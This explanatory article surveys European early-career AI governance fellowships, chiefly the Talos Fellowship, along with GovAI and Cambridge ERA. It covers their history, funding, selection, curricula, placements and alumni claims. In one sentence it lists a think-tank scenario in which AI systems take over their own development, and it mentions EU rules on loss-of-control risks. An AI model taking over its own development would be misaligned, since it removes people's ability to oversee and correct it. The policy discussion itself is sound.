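# Early-career fellowships in European AI governance: the Talos, GovAI, Cambridge ERA and London programmes

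## What these fellowships are and the job market they feed

Early-career fellowships in AI governance are short, paid programmes for people who want to work on AI policy but have little experience of it. AI governance means the laws, standards, company practices and international agreements that steer how people build and use AI, and the research that informs them. The best-known European programmes are the Talos Fellowship in Brussels, the seasonal fellowships of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, and the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (ERA). Pivotal and MATS, which also run in London, mix policy projects with technical research. Fellows start together as a cohort and stay for two to six months.

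The programmes share an outlook as well as a format. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because they are concerned about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. ERA advertises its winter 2027 fellowship as research on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Talos Network, which runs the Talos Fellowship, describes the safe and responsible deployment of advanced AI as the core of its programme.

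### Policy groups in Brussels and London

A policy group is an organisation outside government, usually a think tank or a charity, that tries to inform or change what governments do about AI. Its staff mostly read successive drafts of a law, look for weaknesses, write a report or memo, and take it to the officials and politicians who might use it. Pour Demain, for example, studied whether the EU's AI regulator had enough staff and recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Risto Uuk writes the Future of Life Institute's fortnightly newsletter on the EU's AI law. Talos Network lists both organisations among the places where it funds fellows. GovAI's researchers write policy memos and academic papers and advise decision-makers, and some of its visiting scholars have gone on secondment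 to governments.

Brussels has such groups because the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces part of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, from there. The Commission set up its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules require developers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that a company that breaks the rules can face a fine or lose access to the EU market. How a fairly small office interprets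 its powers therefore matters to every large AI developer, and a group that hopes to influence that interpretation has good reason to be nearby.

Earlier in 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Commission's AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36. Three days later McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These counts do not line up exactly and may not describe the same teams, but they all put the number of specialist posts in the dozens. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism that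 enforcement was still too slow and understaffed.

London's equivalent attraction is the UK government, particularly the AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, studies ways of making them safer, and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It relies on companies' cooperation for early access to models, whereas the AI Office can now demand information and, where necessary, access. Policy groups in London therefore focus on a government that seeks research and advice. There are many such groups, and a former ERA research manager, commenting on ERA's 2024 call for applicants, thought London probably had one of the highest concentrations of AI governance talent in the world.

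The two job markets differ more in their nationality requirements than in their subject matter. Many of the most important posts in the EU institutions are open only to EU citizens, so Talos Network strongly prefers EU citizens, while GovAI takes applications from anywhere.

### Placement fellowships and research fellowships

A placement fellowship trains its fellows and then pays for them to work for some months at an outside host organisation. In a research fellowship, each fellow carries out a supervised project at the programme's own office. Of the best-known programmes, only Talos is built around placements. GovAI and ERA are research fellowships, and fellows who move on to a think tank, ministry or AI company usually do so by taking a job there after the fellowship.

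The spring 2026 Talos fellowship consisted of an eight-week online course on AI policy, a week of talks and workshops in Brussels, and then a paid placement of four to six months. Talos Network told applicants that hosts included the Centre for European Policy Studies, The Future Society and the OECD's AI policy observatory. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, took three fellows in October 2025. One joined its foresight team to write scenarios of how AI might develop. The other two joined its advanced AI team to work on policy research and outreach and on the overlap between AI safety and EU policy. Talos Network paid for the placements, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. Fellows are not guaranteed a placement, since hosts may interview them first, and those who don't secure one move to a Training Track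 that doesn't include a placement.

GovAI's fellowship is closer to a short research post. Fellows spend three months at its London office on a salary of £12,000. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, they explore the field for the first two weeks, then choose a question with a supervisor's help, and may produce anything from a journal article to an opinion piece. ERA's fellowship lasts ten weeks in Cambridge and pays £10,000. Each fellow has a mentor who knows the subject, and research managers help fellows choose, plan and finish a project, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. Fellows work in one of three streams: governance, technical safety, and technical AI governance, which includes measuring how much computing power a developer uses and checking whether a company's statements about its models are true.

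One GovAI track falls between the two types. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes a fellowship for work other than traditional research, on projects proposed by GovAI or outside bodies. In summer 2026 those bodies included the AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Past projects have included a series of memos for live policy work and a training programme for policymakers. A fellow may therefore spend three months working for an outside organisation from GovAI's office.

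The distinction affects what a fellow can show an employer. After a placement, the host has watched the fellow do the job for months and can hire or recommend them. A research fellow leaves with a finished piece of work under their own name and a supervisor's reference, but has yet to learn what daily life in a policy group is like. The distinction also affects how to interpret the programmes' alumni figures, because a Talos fellow on placement already works in AI policy during the fellowship.

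### How the programmes began and grew

GovAI is the oldest of the three organisations and published its first research agenda in 2018. The other two grew out of small projects in 2021 and 2022. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) began at the University of Cambridge in April 2021 and ran a summer research fellowship on existential risks of every kind. More than 60% of its 2022 fellows were undergraduates. A new nonprofit, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), took over the fellowship for 2023.

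Talos began as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which the training organisation Training for Good launched in 2022. *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* set out the structure the programme still has: a summer study group, a week in Brussels, and then either a placement of about three months or a month's stipend and help with job applications. At the end of 2023, Training for Good began hiring staff for a separate organisation to run the fellowship. About 30 people had been through it by then, and the plan was to run two cohorts a year from 2024 and take more than 30 people that year. For scale, the same announcement put the number of people in the world working directly on catastrophic AI risks at around 400.

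In 2024 ERA dropped biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war and confined itself to AI. In the comments under the announcement, a former research manager asked why, and someone replying on ERA's behalf cited Cambridge's AI research centres and the success of earlier fellows who had worked on AI. Two former research managers doubted the second reason. One recalled that the AI fellows had been more senior on average, and far more numerous, than the others. The other noted that only seven fellows had ever worked on climate change, too few for a fair comparison. This second manager thought the job market was a better argument, because junior people could find work on AI risk much more easily than work on extreme risks in the other fields. That argument is more persuasive, since a training programme has limited use where nobody is hiring beginners.

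The programmes have grown quickly since then. Talos Network now trains about 50 people a year and has budgeted €2.5 million for 2026. By August 2026 it had 130 alumni, a new programme for senior professionals and a pilot to help people found policy organisations. Even so, it still described Europe's field as "thin relative to the scale of the problem". ERA has lengthened its fellowship from eight weeks to ten and offers its strongest fellows funded extensions of six months or more. GovAI runs fellowships in London twice a year and has added a parallel programme in Washington.

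### Who pays

Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It distributes the fortune behind Good Ventures, its main funding partner. It has historically supplied most of Talos Network's budget. It also supported the Cambridge fellowship in March 2022, under the fellowship's old name, and then gave £661,720 to the successor, according to Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*. A later grant of £1,876,458 paid for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance, according to Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*. The Long-Term Future Fund, a different grantmaker, backed the first EU Tech Policy Fellowship.

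Grantmakers call this kind of spending field-building or capacity-building. Its purpose is to increase the number of people working on a problem and improve their skills and connections, instead of paying directly for research or advocacy. Fellowships are one form of it; Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* also covers courses, conferences, local groups and podcasts. Asya, who works on the team responsible, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The sums are rising, and Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work of all kinds in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

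Asya's case for the spending is a multiplier argument. Someone who spends a few weeks or months persuading an equally able friend to make a career of AI safety adds a whole career of work to the field, while spending that time on safety work directly adds only those weeks or months. The argument holds only if the direct work given up is not exceptionally valuable and if it is possible to change people's careers on purpose. As evidence for the second condition, Asya cites a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% of whom put a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. But the team had picked people who were already in the field or close to it, so the survey could not show how many others had passed through the same programmes and left. The most common answers were university groups and 80,000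 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and none of the three European fellowships appears in the published list of frequent ones.

Funders, programmes and employers in this field also draw on the same people. One person Asya describes went from an Oxford student group to the Cambridge fellowship, then to GovAI's, and then applied to Open Philanthropy itself.

### What employers told 80,000 Hours in 2025

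The closest thing to a survey of demand comes from 80,000 Hours, itself a grantee of Coefficient Giving. Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations whom they expected to hire, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. Barnes (2025) published the results that September in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*.

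Several programmes came up more than once as good ways to build skills. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* lists them in this order:

1. BlueDot's courses, which teach the basics of AI safety and governance online
2. the Talos Fellowship
3. MATS
4. GovAI's fellowships
5. the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship
6. the Pivotal Research Fellowship

Second place is striking for a programme as young as Talos, and Talos Network has since used it in fundraising, but the list is weak evidence. Barnes gave no count of mentions, so the gap between second place and sixth could be one or two answers out of 38. The respondents ran technical as well as policy organisations, and the published summary does not separate them. They were also naming good steps for someone who wants to learn, not the programmes whose graduates they had hired or would prefer.

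Employers reported trouble finding people who could serve as chief of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The last shortage fits the nationality rule in Brussels. An organisation that wants someone who could later move to the AI Office has to hire an EU citizen, and few EU citizens have worked on advanced AI.

It is harder to see how short fellowships for newcomers could fix the shortage of policy experience, because four months is too short to build a career in government. 80,000 Hours reported that one to three years of policy experience seemed to be plenty, and that this could include legal work, contributing to public consultations or building relationships with people in the field. Several respondents added that someone who is talented, or who has spent one to three years building a relevant skill, might need only a BlueDot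 course or a fellowship to learn enough about AI for a non-technical post. If they are right, a fellowship works best as a supplement to an existing profession, such as law or a junior civil service job, though employers disagree about how senior their hires need to be.

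## The Talos Fellowship: training in Brussels policy and a route to a placement

The Talos Fellowship began as an experiment at Training for Good, under the name EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Conrad writes in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* that Cillian Crosson founded Training for Good in 2021 through Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. The organisation tried many projects in its first year, dropped most of them, and decided to run only fellowships that place people directly in jobs. It named two for its second year, the EU Tech Policy Fellowship and the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists.

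### From one summer cohort to a separate organisation

The first edition, in 2022, drew 32 applications, according to a fundraising appeal by Talos Network (2024). Longterm Wiki's *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers* lists a $69,000 grant in July 2022 for a planned group of about ten trainees. The study group took about five hours a week for six weeks, so a student could fit it around a degree.

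Training for Good expected many applicants to be recent graduates or students near the end of their studies. It said openly that the programme was for "EAs", followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. It thought many promising people of this kind never applied for technology policy jobs because they lacked contacts, confidence or skill at writing applications. The programme's design reflects this view. A week of introductions in Brussels and a few months at a think tank can provide contacts and confidence fairly quickly, though six weeks of part-time reading won't make anyone an expert in European law.

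For 2023, Training for Good added a second week in Brussels, at the start of the programme. Fellows were to visit in late June to learn how the city's policy circles work and set their own goals, read through July and August, and return in September to turn the reading into a policy proposal. By then, Training for Good was also more specific about the jobs it had in mind. Fellows might work on the technical standards that would follow the AI Act, its enforcement, export controls, or the last stage of negotiations over the Act.

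The fellowship later dropped the extra visit. *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open* advertised an eight-week course followed by a single ten-day trip. By spring 2025 the trip lasted seven days, according to Opportunities for Youth (2024), a listings site. The format has been stable since.

| Edition | Online course | Time in Brussels | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 weeks | One week | About 3 months |
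| 2023 | 6–7 weeks | One week in June, one in September | About 5 months |
| Winter 2024 | 8 weeks | 10 days | 4–6 months |
| Spring 2025 | 8 weeks | 7 days | 4–6 months |
| Spring 2026 | 8 weeks | 7 days | 4–6 months |

The fellowship moved to two cohorts a year in 2024, the change with the largest effect on its numbers. At about the same time, Training for Good split in two, with journalism going to Tarbell and European policy to a new body. Training for Good first called the new body Talos Institute, after the bronze giant who guards Europa from pirates in Greek myth, and told applicants for the top job that they could propose a different name. It became Talos Network. Its number of graduates rose from about 30 in December 2023 to 66 a year later, as planned. Crosson, who had stayed on as interim director, then left to run Tarbell, and Talos Network began looking for a chief executive.

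### The external evaluation

Training for Good doubled the size of the fellowship before it had firm evidence that the fellowship worked. It measured its programmes by the number of career changes, adjusted for how much good the new job did and whether the person would have made the change anyway. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* notes that this figure usually took more than a year to produce and that the current programmes had been running for a year or less, so there was little reliable data. An external review planned for October 2023 was meant to estimate how fellows' careers differed from what they would have been without the programme.

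That December, Training for Good wrote that the evaluation was under way and that it expected to publish the results in early 2024. Meanwhile, it cited "initial indicators" as its reason for moving to two cohorts. Neither Training for Good nor Talos Network appears to have published the evaluation since. Talos Network argued at length in its 2025 and 2026 fundraising appeals that the programme works, but did not mention the evaluation in either, though a good result would have helped its case.

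There may be an innocent explanation. The organisation was splitting in two at the time, and a study of about 30 people might not have reached a clear answer. It is still a loss, because the review would have had someone outside the organisation examine the one question that alumni counts can't settle. Outsiders now have to rely on figures that Talos Network compiled about itself.

### Selection

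Getting an offer for the spring 2026 cohort took an applicant four hours at most, going by the times Talos Network gave for each stage:

1. An application form with a CV and short essay questions, which takes less than an hour.
2. For shortlisted applicants, a work test of about 90 minutes (a timed task resembling the job) and an automated interview of about 30 minutes.
3. A live interview of less than an hour with a member of the fellowship team, with general questions and questions about how the applicant would handle particular situations in technology policy.

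Applications were open from 22 September to 25 October 2025, and Talos Network planned to choose its fellows in December. It made offers after the live interview, and some fellows then had another interview with a possible host.

In 2022 the prospective host took part in the main interview, so the programme and the host chose the fellow together. The 2023 edition added a round of small tasks and a personality test, and selection ran from December to the beginning of March. The current process is quicker and has no personality test, but the host decides only after the fellowship offer. Applicants therefore run a greater risk of winning a fellowship without the placement that attracted them to it.

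Applicants need an undergraduate degree, and many fellows have a master's or a doctorate. Talos Network accepts people from any subject but especially seeks backgrounds in machine learning or public policy. It asks for a deep interest in AI, the stamina to work under pressure in Brussels, and the ability to explain complicated ideas to different audiences.

In 2022 and 2023 only EU citizens could apply. Talos has since replaced this rule with a strong preference for EU citizens, based on the nationality rules for posts in the EU institutions. That is a good reason for applicants aiming at the Commission, but a weaker one for those aiming at think tanks, which can hire other nationalities, or at the international organisations that Talos Network was adding to its list of hosts in late 2024. A preference is therefore more sensible than a strict requirement for this mix of employers.

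Demand has grown much faster than the number of places. Talos Network reported nearly 1,000 applications for spring 2025, about thirty times the 2022 figure. Mason-Williams (2025), a fellow in that cohort, writes in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* that he was one of 20 people chosen from "thousands of applicants". Talos is the better source because it received the applications, while he was writing nearly a year after his selection. Based on Talos's count and his figure of 20 places, about 2% of applications succeeded.

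### The eight-week course

The online course for spring 2026 ran from 28 January to 18 March. Fellows did set readings each week, heard from guest speakers, and wrote a policy brief on a subject of their choice for publication at the end. Talos Network described seven weekly themes for the eight weeks:

1. What advanced AI may soon be able to do, which risks that creates for society, and what policymakers can do about them.
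2. How the EU, the US and China regulate AI, including the choice between broad principles and detailed rules.
3. The EU's other digital laws, chiefly the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and what people post on them, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies.
4. Europe's attempt to build its own computing infrastructure and AI industry.
5. Geopolitics and national security, including whether export controls work.
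6. Influence from outside national governments: international organisations, standards bodies, campaign groups and companies.
7. AI's effects on growth, jobs and the concentration of economic power.

Only the first week is mainly about AI systems and their dangers. The second covers regulation in general, and the rest is about the politics around it. This balance is defensible for people who will work in Brussels, where officials who deal with AI safety also hear constantly about competitiveness and dependence on American technology. A fellow who can discuss only catastrophic risk would be of limited use to most host organisations. But someone who arrives knowing little about how AI models work will not learn much about it from the course.

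The course's themes have changed less than the law it covers. An early outline, Training for Good's *Curriculum TFG Tech Policy Fellowship*, planned about 60 hours of study, 60% of it on AI governance. It covered near-term problems such as recommender systems and discriminatory algorithms, the safety of more general AI, great-power conflict, military uses, the semiconductor market and Europe's hopes for its own AI industry. The AI Act was still a proposal then. Fellows now study it as a law that a regulator is enforcing, which makes the course more directly useful for a job.

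Mason-Williams took the course alongside a PhD. Each week he and the other fellows read about a topic and then debated it. Topics included compute governance (rules about the chips and data centres that AI developers need), global regulation, geopolitics and the economy. The speakers included Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model around the time the course began, and the fellows argued over its implications for global technology and for how companies finance AI. Mason-Williams counts this kind of exchange among the main benefits of the programme.

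The policy brief gives fellows something to show employers. In the 80,000 Hours survey, the heads of AI safety organisations strongly advised job-seekers to publish their work, because employers need evidence that an applicant can do the job. A brief written in eight weeks alongside a degree or a job is modest evidence, but more than most newcomers have.

### The week in Brussels

The spring 2026 cohort's week in Brussels was due to start on 21 March, three days after the course ended. Talos Network offered talks on designing, communicating and implementing policy; question-and-answer sessions with people who work on AI governance; and workshops in which fellows role-play the policy process. It says past guests have included think tank directors, senior officials from the Commission and Parliament, and policy leads from the leading AI companies.

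Mason-Williams's week in March 2025 followed the same pattern. His cohort met people from the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office and DG Connect, the Commission department that includes the AI Office. They practised pitching a new policy, studied the stages of EU lawmaking and worked on strategic communication. They finished the week with drinks at Place du Luxembourg, the square outside the European Parliament where people who work in EU politics socialise. This was probably useful, because much of what newcomers to Brussels lack is knowing whom to contact, which they cannot learn from readings.

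According to Talos Network, participants consistently rate the week as one of the most valuable parts of the fellowship. In late 2024 it put the cost of the event at $60,000. A year later it told donors that €1,000 would support one fellow's attendance. That comes to only €20,000 for a cohort of 20, so the per-fellow figure presumably excludes the venue, staff and other shared costs.

Mason-Williams mentions no placement of his own, but the fellowship changed what he did with his research. He wrote a paper, *Reproducibility: The New Frontier in AI Governance*, which argues that policymakers cannot rely on AI research that other scientists cannot reproduce. It recommends that researchers register their experiments in advance, use proper significance tests and large enough samples, and publish negative results. He presented the work at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference in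 2025 and now helps to organise events for Talos alumni in London. His doctoral training centre published his account as news, and it ends by encouraging readers to apply, so it is unlikely to criticise the programme. Still, it shows how someone can benefit from the training without leaving their field.

### The Policy Leaders Programme

Talos Network announced its second programme, the Policy Leaders Programme, in its appeal for 2026. It is meant for professionals with ten or more years' experience who could step straight into senior jobs or found organisations but find it hard to change direction in mid-career. Someone with a mortgage and a department to run usually can't live on a modest stipend for six months, as a junior fellow can.

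By the autumn 2026 round, the fellowship had replaced its single experience threshold with two, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026). People with at least eight years' experience could apply for a 12-month placement at an organisation that works on AI, with base pay of €5,000 a month in Brussels, adjusted for other cities. People with at least twelve years could apply for a track without a placement, meant for those who want to bring AI governance into their current jobs.

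Both groups were to take an online course from 10 September to 22 October, at about ten hours a week, with sessions every Thursday so that they could keep working full-time. The week in Brussels was from 3 to 9 October. Participants also received mentoring, career coaching and help with the cost of attending conferences.

A year's pay at that rate is €60,000, but Talos Network had told donors in its appeal that €50,000 would fund one 12-month senior placement. Either the cost rose between the plan and the launch, or Talos Network expects someone else, perhaps the host, to cover the difference.

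There is little information about how the first round went. In August 2026 Talos Network wrote that the programme was growing "after a strong first pilot", but it gave no figures for applicants, participants or job moves. In its appeal it had said that it did not know whether experienced fellows would have more effect than junior ones, or have it sooner. Its conversations with host organisations suggested that a shortage of senior people was a major bottleneck, but it called the idea untested. One pilot with 12-month placements could hardly have tested it by August. Talos Network is recruiting again, with a deadline of 6 December 2026, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Leaders Programme*.

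The newest part of the Talos Fellowship is an Incubation Track for people who want to start a policy organisation instead of joining one. If this trial goes well, a separate cohort will begin in February 2027. Talos Network alumni have already helped to found the Arq Foundation, the KIRA Center and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA.

### Budget and funders

The Long-Term Future Fund backed the first edition, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, another small fund linked to effective altruism, supported the second. The EA Infrastructure Fund contributed $114,000, according to Longterm Wiki records.

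Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, soon became a much more important funder. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* records two grants totalling $461,069 for two cohorts of the fellowship and for Training for Good's running costs. The funder then gave Talos Network $662,378, according to Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support*, and two further grants totalling $1,493,840, according to Good Ventures. These published grants total about $2.6 million, less than Talos Network's budget for a single year at its present size.

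The risk of relying on one funder became obvious at the end of 2024, when Talos Network had money only until January 2025 and still needed most of its $2.9 million budget for that year. It wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would have to consider pausing its work if it did not raise a significant amount within two months. David Conrad, its talent lead, posted a similar appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, but the appeal raised nothing, according to its Manifund page.

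The spring 2025 cohort went ahead anyway. Open Philanthropy made the larger pair of grants after its July 2024 support. The published record does not give their date, but they may have kept the programme open. If they did, Talos Network became more dependent on its main donor.

Talos Network's 2026 budget is €2.5 million, roughly the same as in 2025. It expected previous donors to supply about 80% and looked for the remaining €500,000 elsewhere, starting with an appeal for €200,000. Part of its case for the appeal was that governments and some think tanks may hesitate to accept staff whose salary comes entirely from one American donor, or their rules may forbid it. It therefore reserved the new money for placements in European government institutions. Talos Network acknowledged that it had only early evidence that the source of funding matters to European institutions, and that it wasn't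 sure government placements do more good than think-tank ones.

Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026), published on 17 July, records a new grant of $129,000 for the fellowship, about 4% of a year's budget. The grant goes only a little way towards the stated aim, because the Future of Life Institute is itself an American non-profit and hosts Talos fellows. In late 2024, Talos Network hoped that by 2030 five or more large foundations would each be giving it over $1 million a year. So far there is public evidence of one funder on that scale.

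### The claim that 70% of alumni moved into AI policy

Talos Network's main evidence of success is that 58 of 83 alumni (70%) moved between 2022 and 2025 into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". Its examples are posts at the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies, the UK's AI Security Institute and more than a dozen think tanks. Talos Network does not define these roles further or list the 58 people in its appeal.

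The missing definition matters because several borderline cases could change the figure. The count might include six-month placements that Talos Network pays for, or only jobs that came afterwards. The 58 might or might not include someone who took a policy job in 2023 and left in 2024. Mason-Williams, who stayed in his PhD and wrote a paper on AI governance, would count under a broad definition but not a strict one. Some fellows had worked on AI policy before they applied, so they had no transition to make.

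The denominator of 83 is also smaller than the alumni network, which Talos Network describes in the same appeal as having over 100 people. Timing probably explains most of the gap. There were 66 graduates in late 2024, and the 20 fellows of spring 2025 would bring the total to 86. The next cohort would still have been on placement when Talos Network wrote the appeal, and it is reasonable to leave them out because they had not yet had time to look for a job.

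Talos Network may also have left out alumni it could not trace, and people who lose touch are less likely to have stayed in the field. With 100 alumni, the share would still be 58% even if none of the 17 left out had gone into relevant work. So most alumni did go into relevant work under Talos Network's own definition, whatever it is.

By August 2026, Talos Network was reporting 130 alumni and put the share in relevant roles at "over 70%", this time without giving the numbers behind the percentage. If it covered all 130, the number in relevant roles would have risen from 58 to more than 91 in less than a year. The figure probably again covers only those who had time to find work. The targets Conrad published in late 2024 implied a lower share of about half, with more than 400 graduates by 2030 and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers. Those targets may have been cautious, or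 they may have used a stricter definition of a career.

Talos Network also writes that placements significantly increase a fellow's chance of getting a high-impact job. This may be right, but it has not published separate results for fellows with and without placements. Such results would be hard to interpret because Talos says it matches its "top fellows" with hosts, and those fellows would probably have done better in the job market even without a placement.

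One reader of the appeal asked in the comments whether Talos fellows do more to reduce existential risk from AI than "the counterfactual hire", the person who would otherwise have got the job. The 70% figure would not show this even if it were measured perfectly.

### The claim to be the second-best source of policy talent

In the same appeal, Talos Network wrote that a 2025 survey had ranked it "the #2 source of AI policy talent globally" and presented this as independent validation of its record. This was the 80,000 Hours survey, whose published results contain no such ranking.

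Talos comes second in the list of recommended programmes, but that list covers technical as well as policy work and recommends programmes as good ways to learn, not as sources of recruits. BlueDot's online courses come first, and few employers would say they find their staff through an introductory course. The word "globally" was also added; 80,000 Hours did not claim that its 38 respondents represented employers around the world.

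Talos Network makes a milder claim in its summary at the top of the appeal, saying the survey highlighted it as "a top source of new AI policy talent". That still turns advice to job-seekers into a statement about recruitment. It would be accurate to say that more than one head of an AI safety organisation recommended the Talos Fellowship as a way to learn, and that it came ahead of the older programmes at GovAI and in Cambridge.

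Whether host organisations keep taking fellows is better evidence of what employers think. Talos Network reports that many of its partners have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022 and regard it as their best channel for recruiting full-time staff. The claim about recruitment is Talos's account of its partners' opinions, but the claim about repeat hosting can be partly checked, since The Future Society and the Centre for European Policy Studies appear as hosts in both the first call for applicants and the one for spring 2026. Organisations that had found the fellows a burden would probably have stopped taking them. However, Talos Network raises the money for the placements itself, so a host can keep taking fellows by providing only a desk and some staff time.

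## What a placement in a policy group involves

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels has hosted several Talos fellows and describes their work in some detail on its website. CFG advises policymakers on AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and techniques for cooling the climate. In 2025 it had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff and spent €7.28 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It has its own communications and public affairs staff, so a fellow can see how a policy group produces research and presents it to officials.

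### The fellows who joined in October 2025

The three fellows who arrived in October 2025 had different backgrounds. Thomas Van Damme had studied international relations and diplomacy and had once been a maritime archaeologist. As a disinformation researcher at the University of Antwerp, he developed an index of resilience to misinformation for an EU institution. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Thomas Van Damme*, he then went to the Safe AI Forum, where he studied how inspectors already examine source code, as a precedent for verifying what AI developers do. Jonathan Jacqueminet came from economics and public policy, and Zoe Tzifa-Kratira from machine learning.

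CFG gave each of them work that suited their background, assigning Van Damme to scenarios in the foresight team and Jacqueminet to policy research and outreach in the Advanced AI team. Tzifa-Kratira, also in the Advanced AI team, was to turn technical AI safety research into recommendations policymakers could use. CFG describes her job as partly academic and partly political, because she had to understand the research and work out who had a stake in a proposal and what was politically realistic.

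Other Talos fellows at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) have had similar jobs. Jorge Miguel Teixeira had spent several years advising on climate, defence and foreign policy in the Portuguese parliament. At CFG he researched how governments can prepare to govern AI, tracked EU policy on AI and innovation, and passed CFG's findings to EU policymakers, according to CFG's page *Jorge Miguel Teixeira*. Fabio Marinello builds AI scenarios with modelling tools from economics, according to CFG.

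Teixeira and Van Damme had professional experience but were new to AI policy. Teixeira already knew how a parliament operates, which many researchers take years to learn, and mainly needed to learn the subject and make contacts in Brussels. For someone like him, a placement is more like changing specialism than starting a first job.

### How a policy group produces its work

CFG had described five scenarios for how AI might develop: progress slows; a few companies come to dominate; the United States and China race each other; countries cooperate after a serious incident or a credible warning; or AI systems take over their own development. For CFG's 2026 report on AI preparedness, its staff looked for policies that would help Europe in all five.

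The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with more than forty proposals, according to its *AI Preparedness*. Seven team members independently scored each one from one to three for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how well it would work in each scenario. They also rated their confidence in each proposal and picked a personal top ten. CFG kept twenty and flagged any for which three or more scorers saw serious drawbacks in particular scenarios.

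Public investment in AI safety science did best on all three scales, with CFG rating it very urgent, politically feasible and fairly easy to carry out. A "CERN for AI", a large international research institution modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, scored lower on urgency and political feasibility, and CFG expected it to be hard to set up. CFG acknowledges that the scores rest on expert judgement, not quantitative modelling. The method makes the team's reasoning easier to inspect, but seven colleagues at one think tank are likely to share many assumptions, so their agreement is limited evidence that a policy is good.

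The report's references show that staff were still checking sources on 23 February 2026, when the October fellows were finishing their placements or had up to two months left. The report also built directly on the scenario work that Van Damme had joined CFG to expand. But it is hard to tell what any fellow contributed. CFG does not name the seven scorers in its method description, and the Brussels AGI Collective's *Future-Proofing Europe*, an invitation to a talk about the report, names David Janků of the Advanced AI team as the report's leading author.

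Talos Network tells donors that fellows on placement often write papers that steer the debate in Brussels. That may well be true, but outsiders can rarely check, because think tank staff work collectively and leave much of their work unpublished.

Much of the other work at a policy group is responding to what officials do. Before the European Commission proposes a law or strategy, it often publishes a call for evidence, and outside groups write replies. In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) replied to a call on the Commission's strategy for AI in science. The Commission was worried that European scientists were adopting AI too slowly. CFG's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* argued that the deeper problem was Europe's lack of trustworthy AI of its own, and drew on the group's research for a CERN for AI. A good reply of this kind answers the Commission's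 question and also presents the group's existing proposal again.

CFG spent much of 2025 promoting that proposal. In January it published a blueprint and held a workshop with the news outlet Euractiv. It also sought press coverage in several countries and met policymakers at political and technical levels. In October more than 250 people came to its annual conference in Brussels. CFG credits the blueprint with helping to move the idea to the top of the EU agenda. But the president of the European Commission had raised the idea in 2024, so CFG was at least partly developing something that already had powerful support. Small groups are often useful in this way, and a fellow probably won't originate European policy in six months.

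### Matching, pay and employment

Talos Network matches fellows with hosts, but if a host turns a fellow down after an interview, the fellow moves to the Training Track. According to Talos Network, the interview in the spring 2026 round took up to an hour, and placements began in April, about six months after applications closed. That gave applicants with a job or a lease time to plan, but it also meant months of uncertainty.

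It is unclear how often fellows end up without a host. In late 2024 Conrad wrote that the programme had 17 placements at think tanks and planned to train 35 to 40 fellows over its next two cohorts. That would be enough for fewer than half of the fellows if 17 was the yearly total, or for nearly all of them if each cohort had 17. Some fellows also have reasons not to want a placement, such as an unfinished doctorate.

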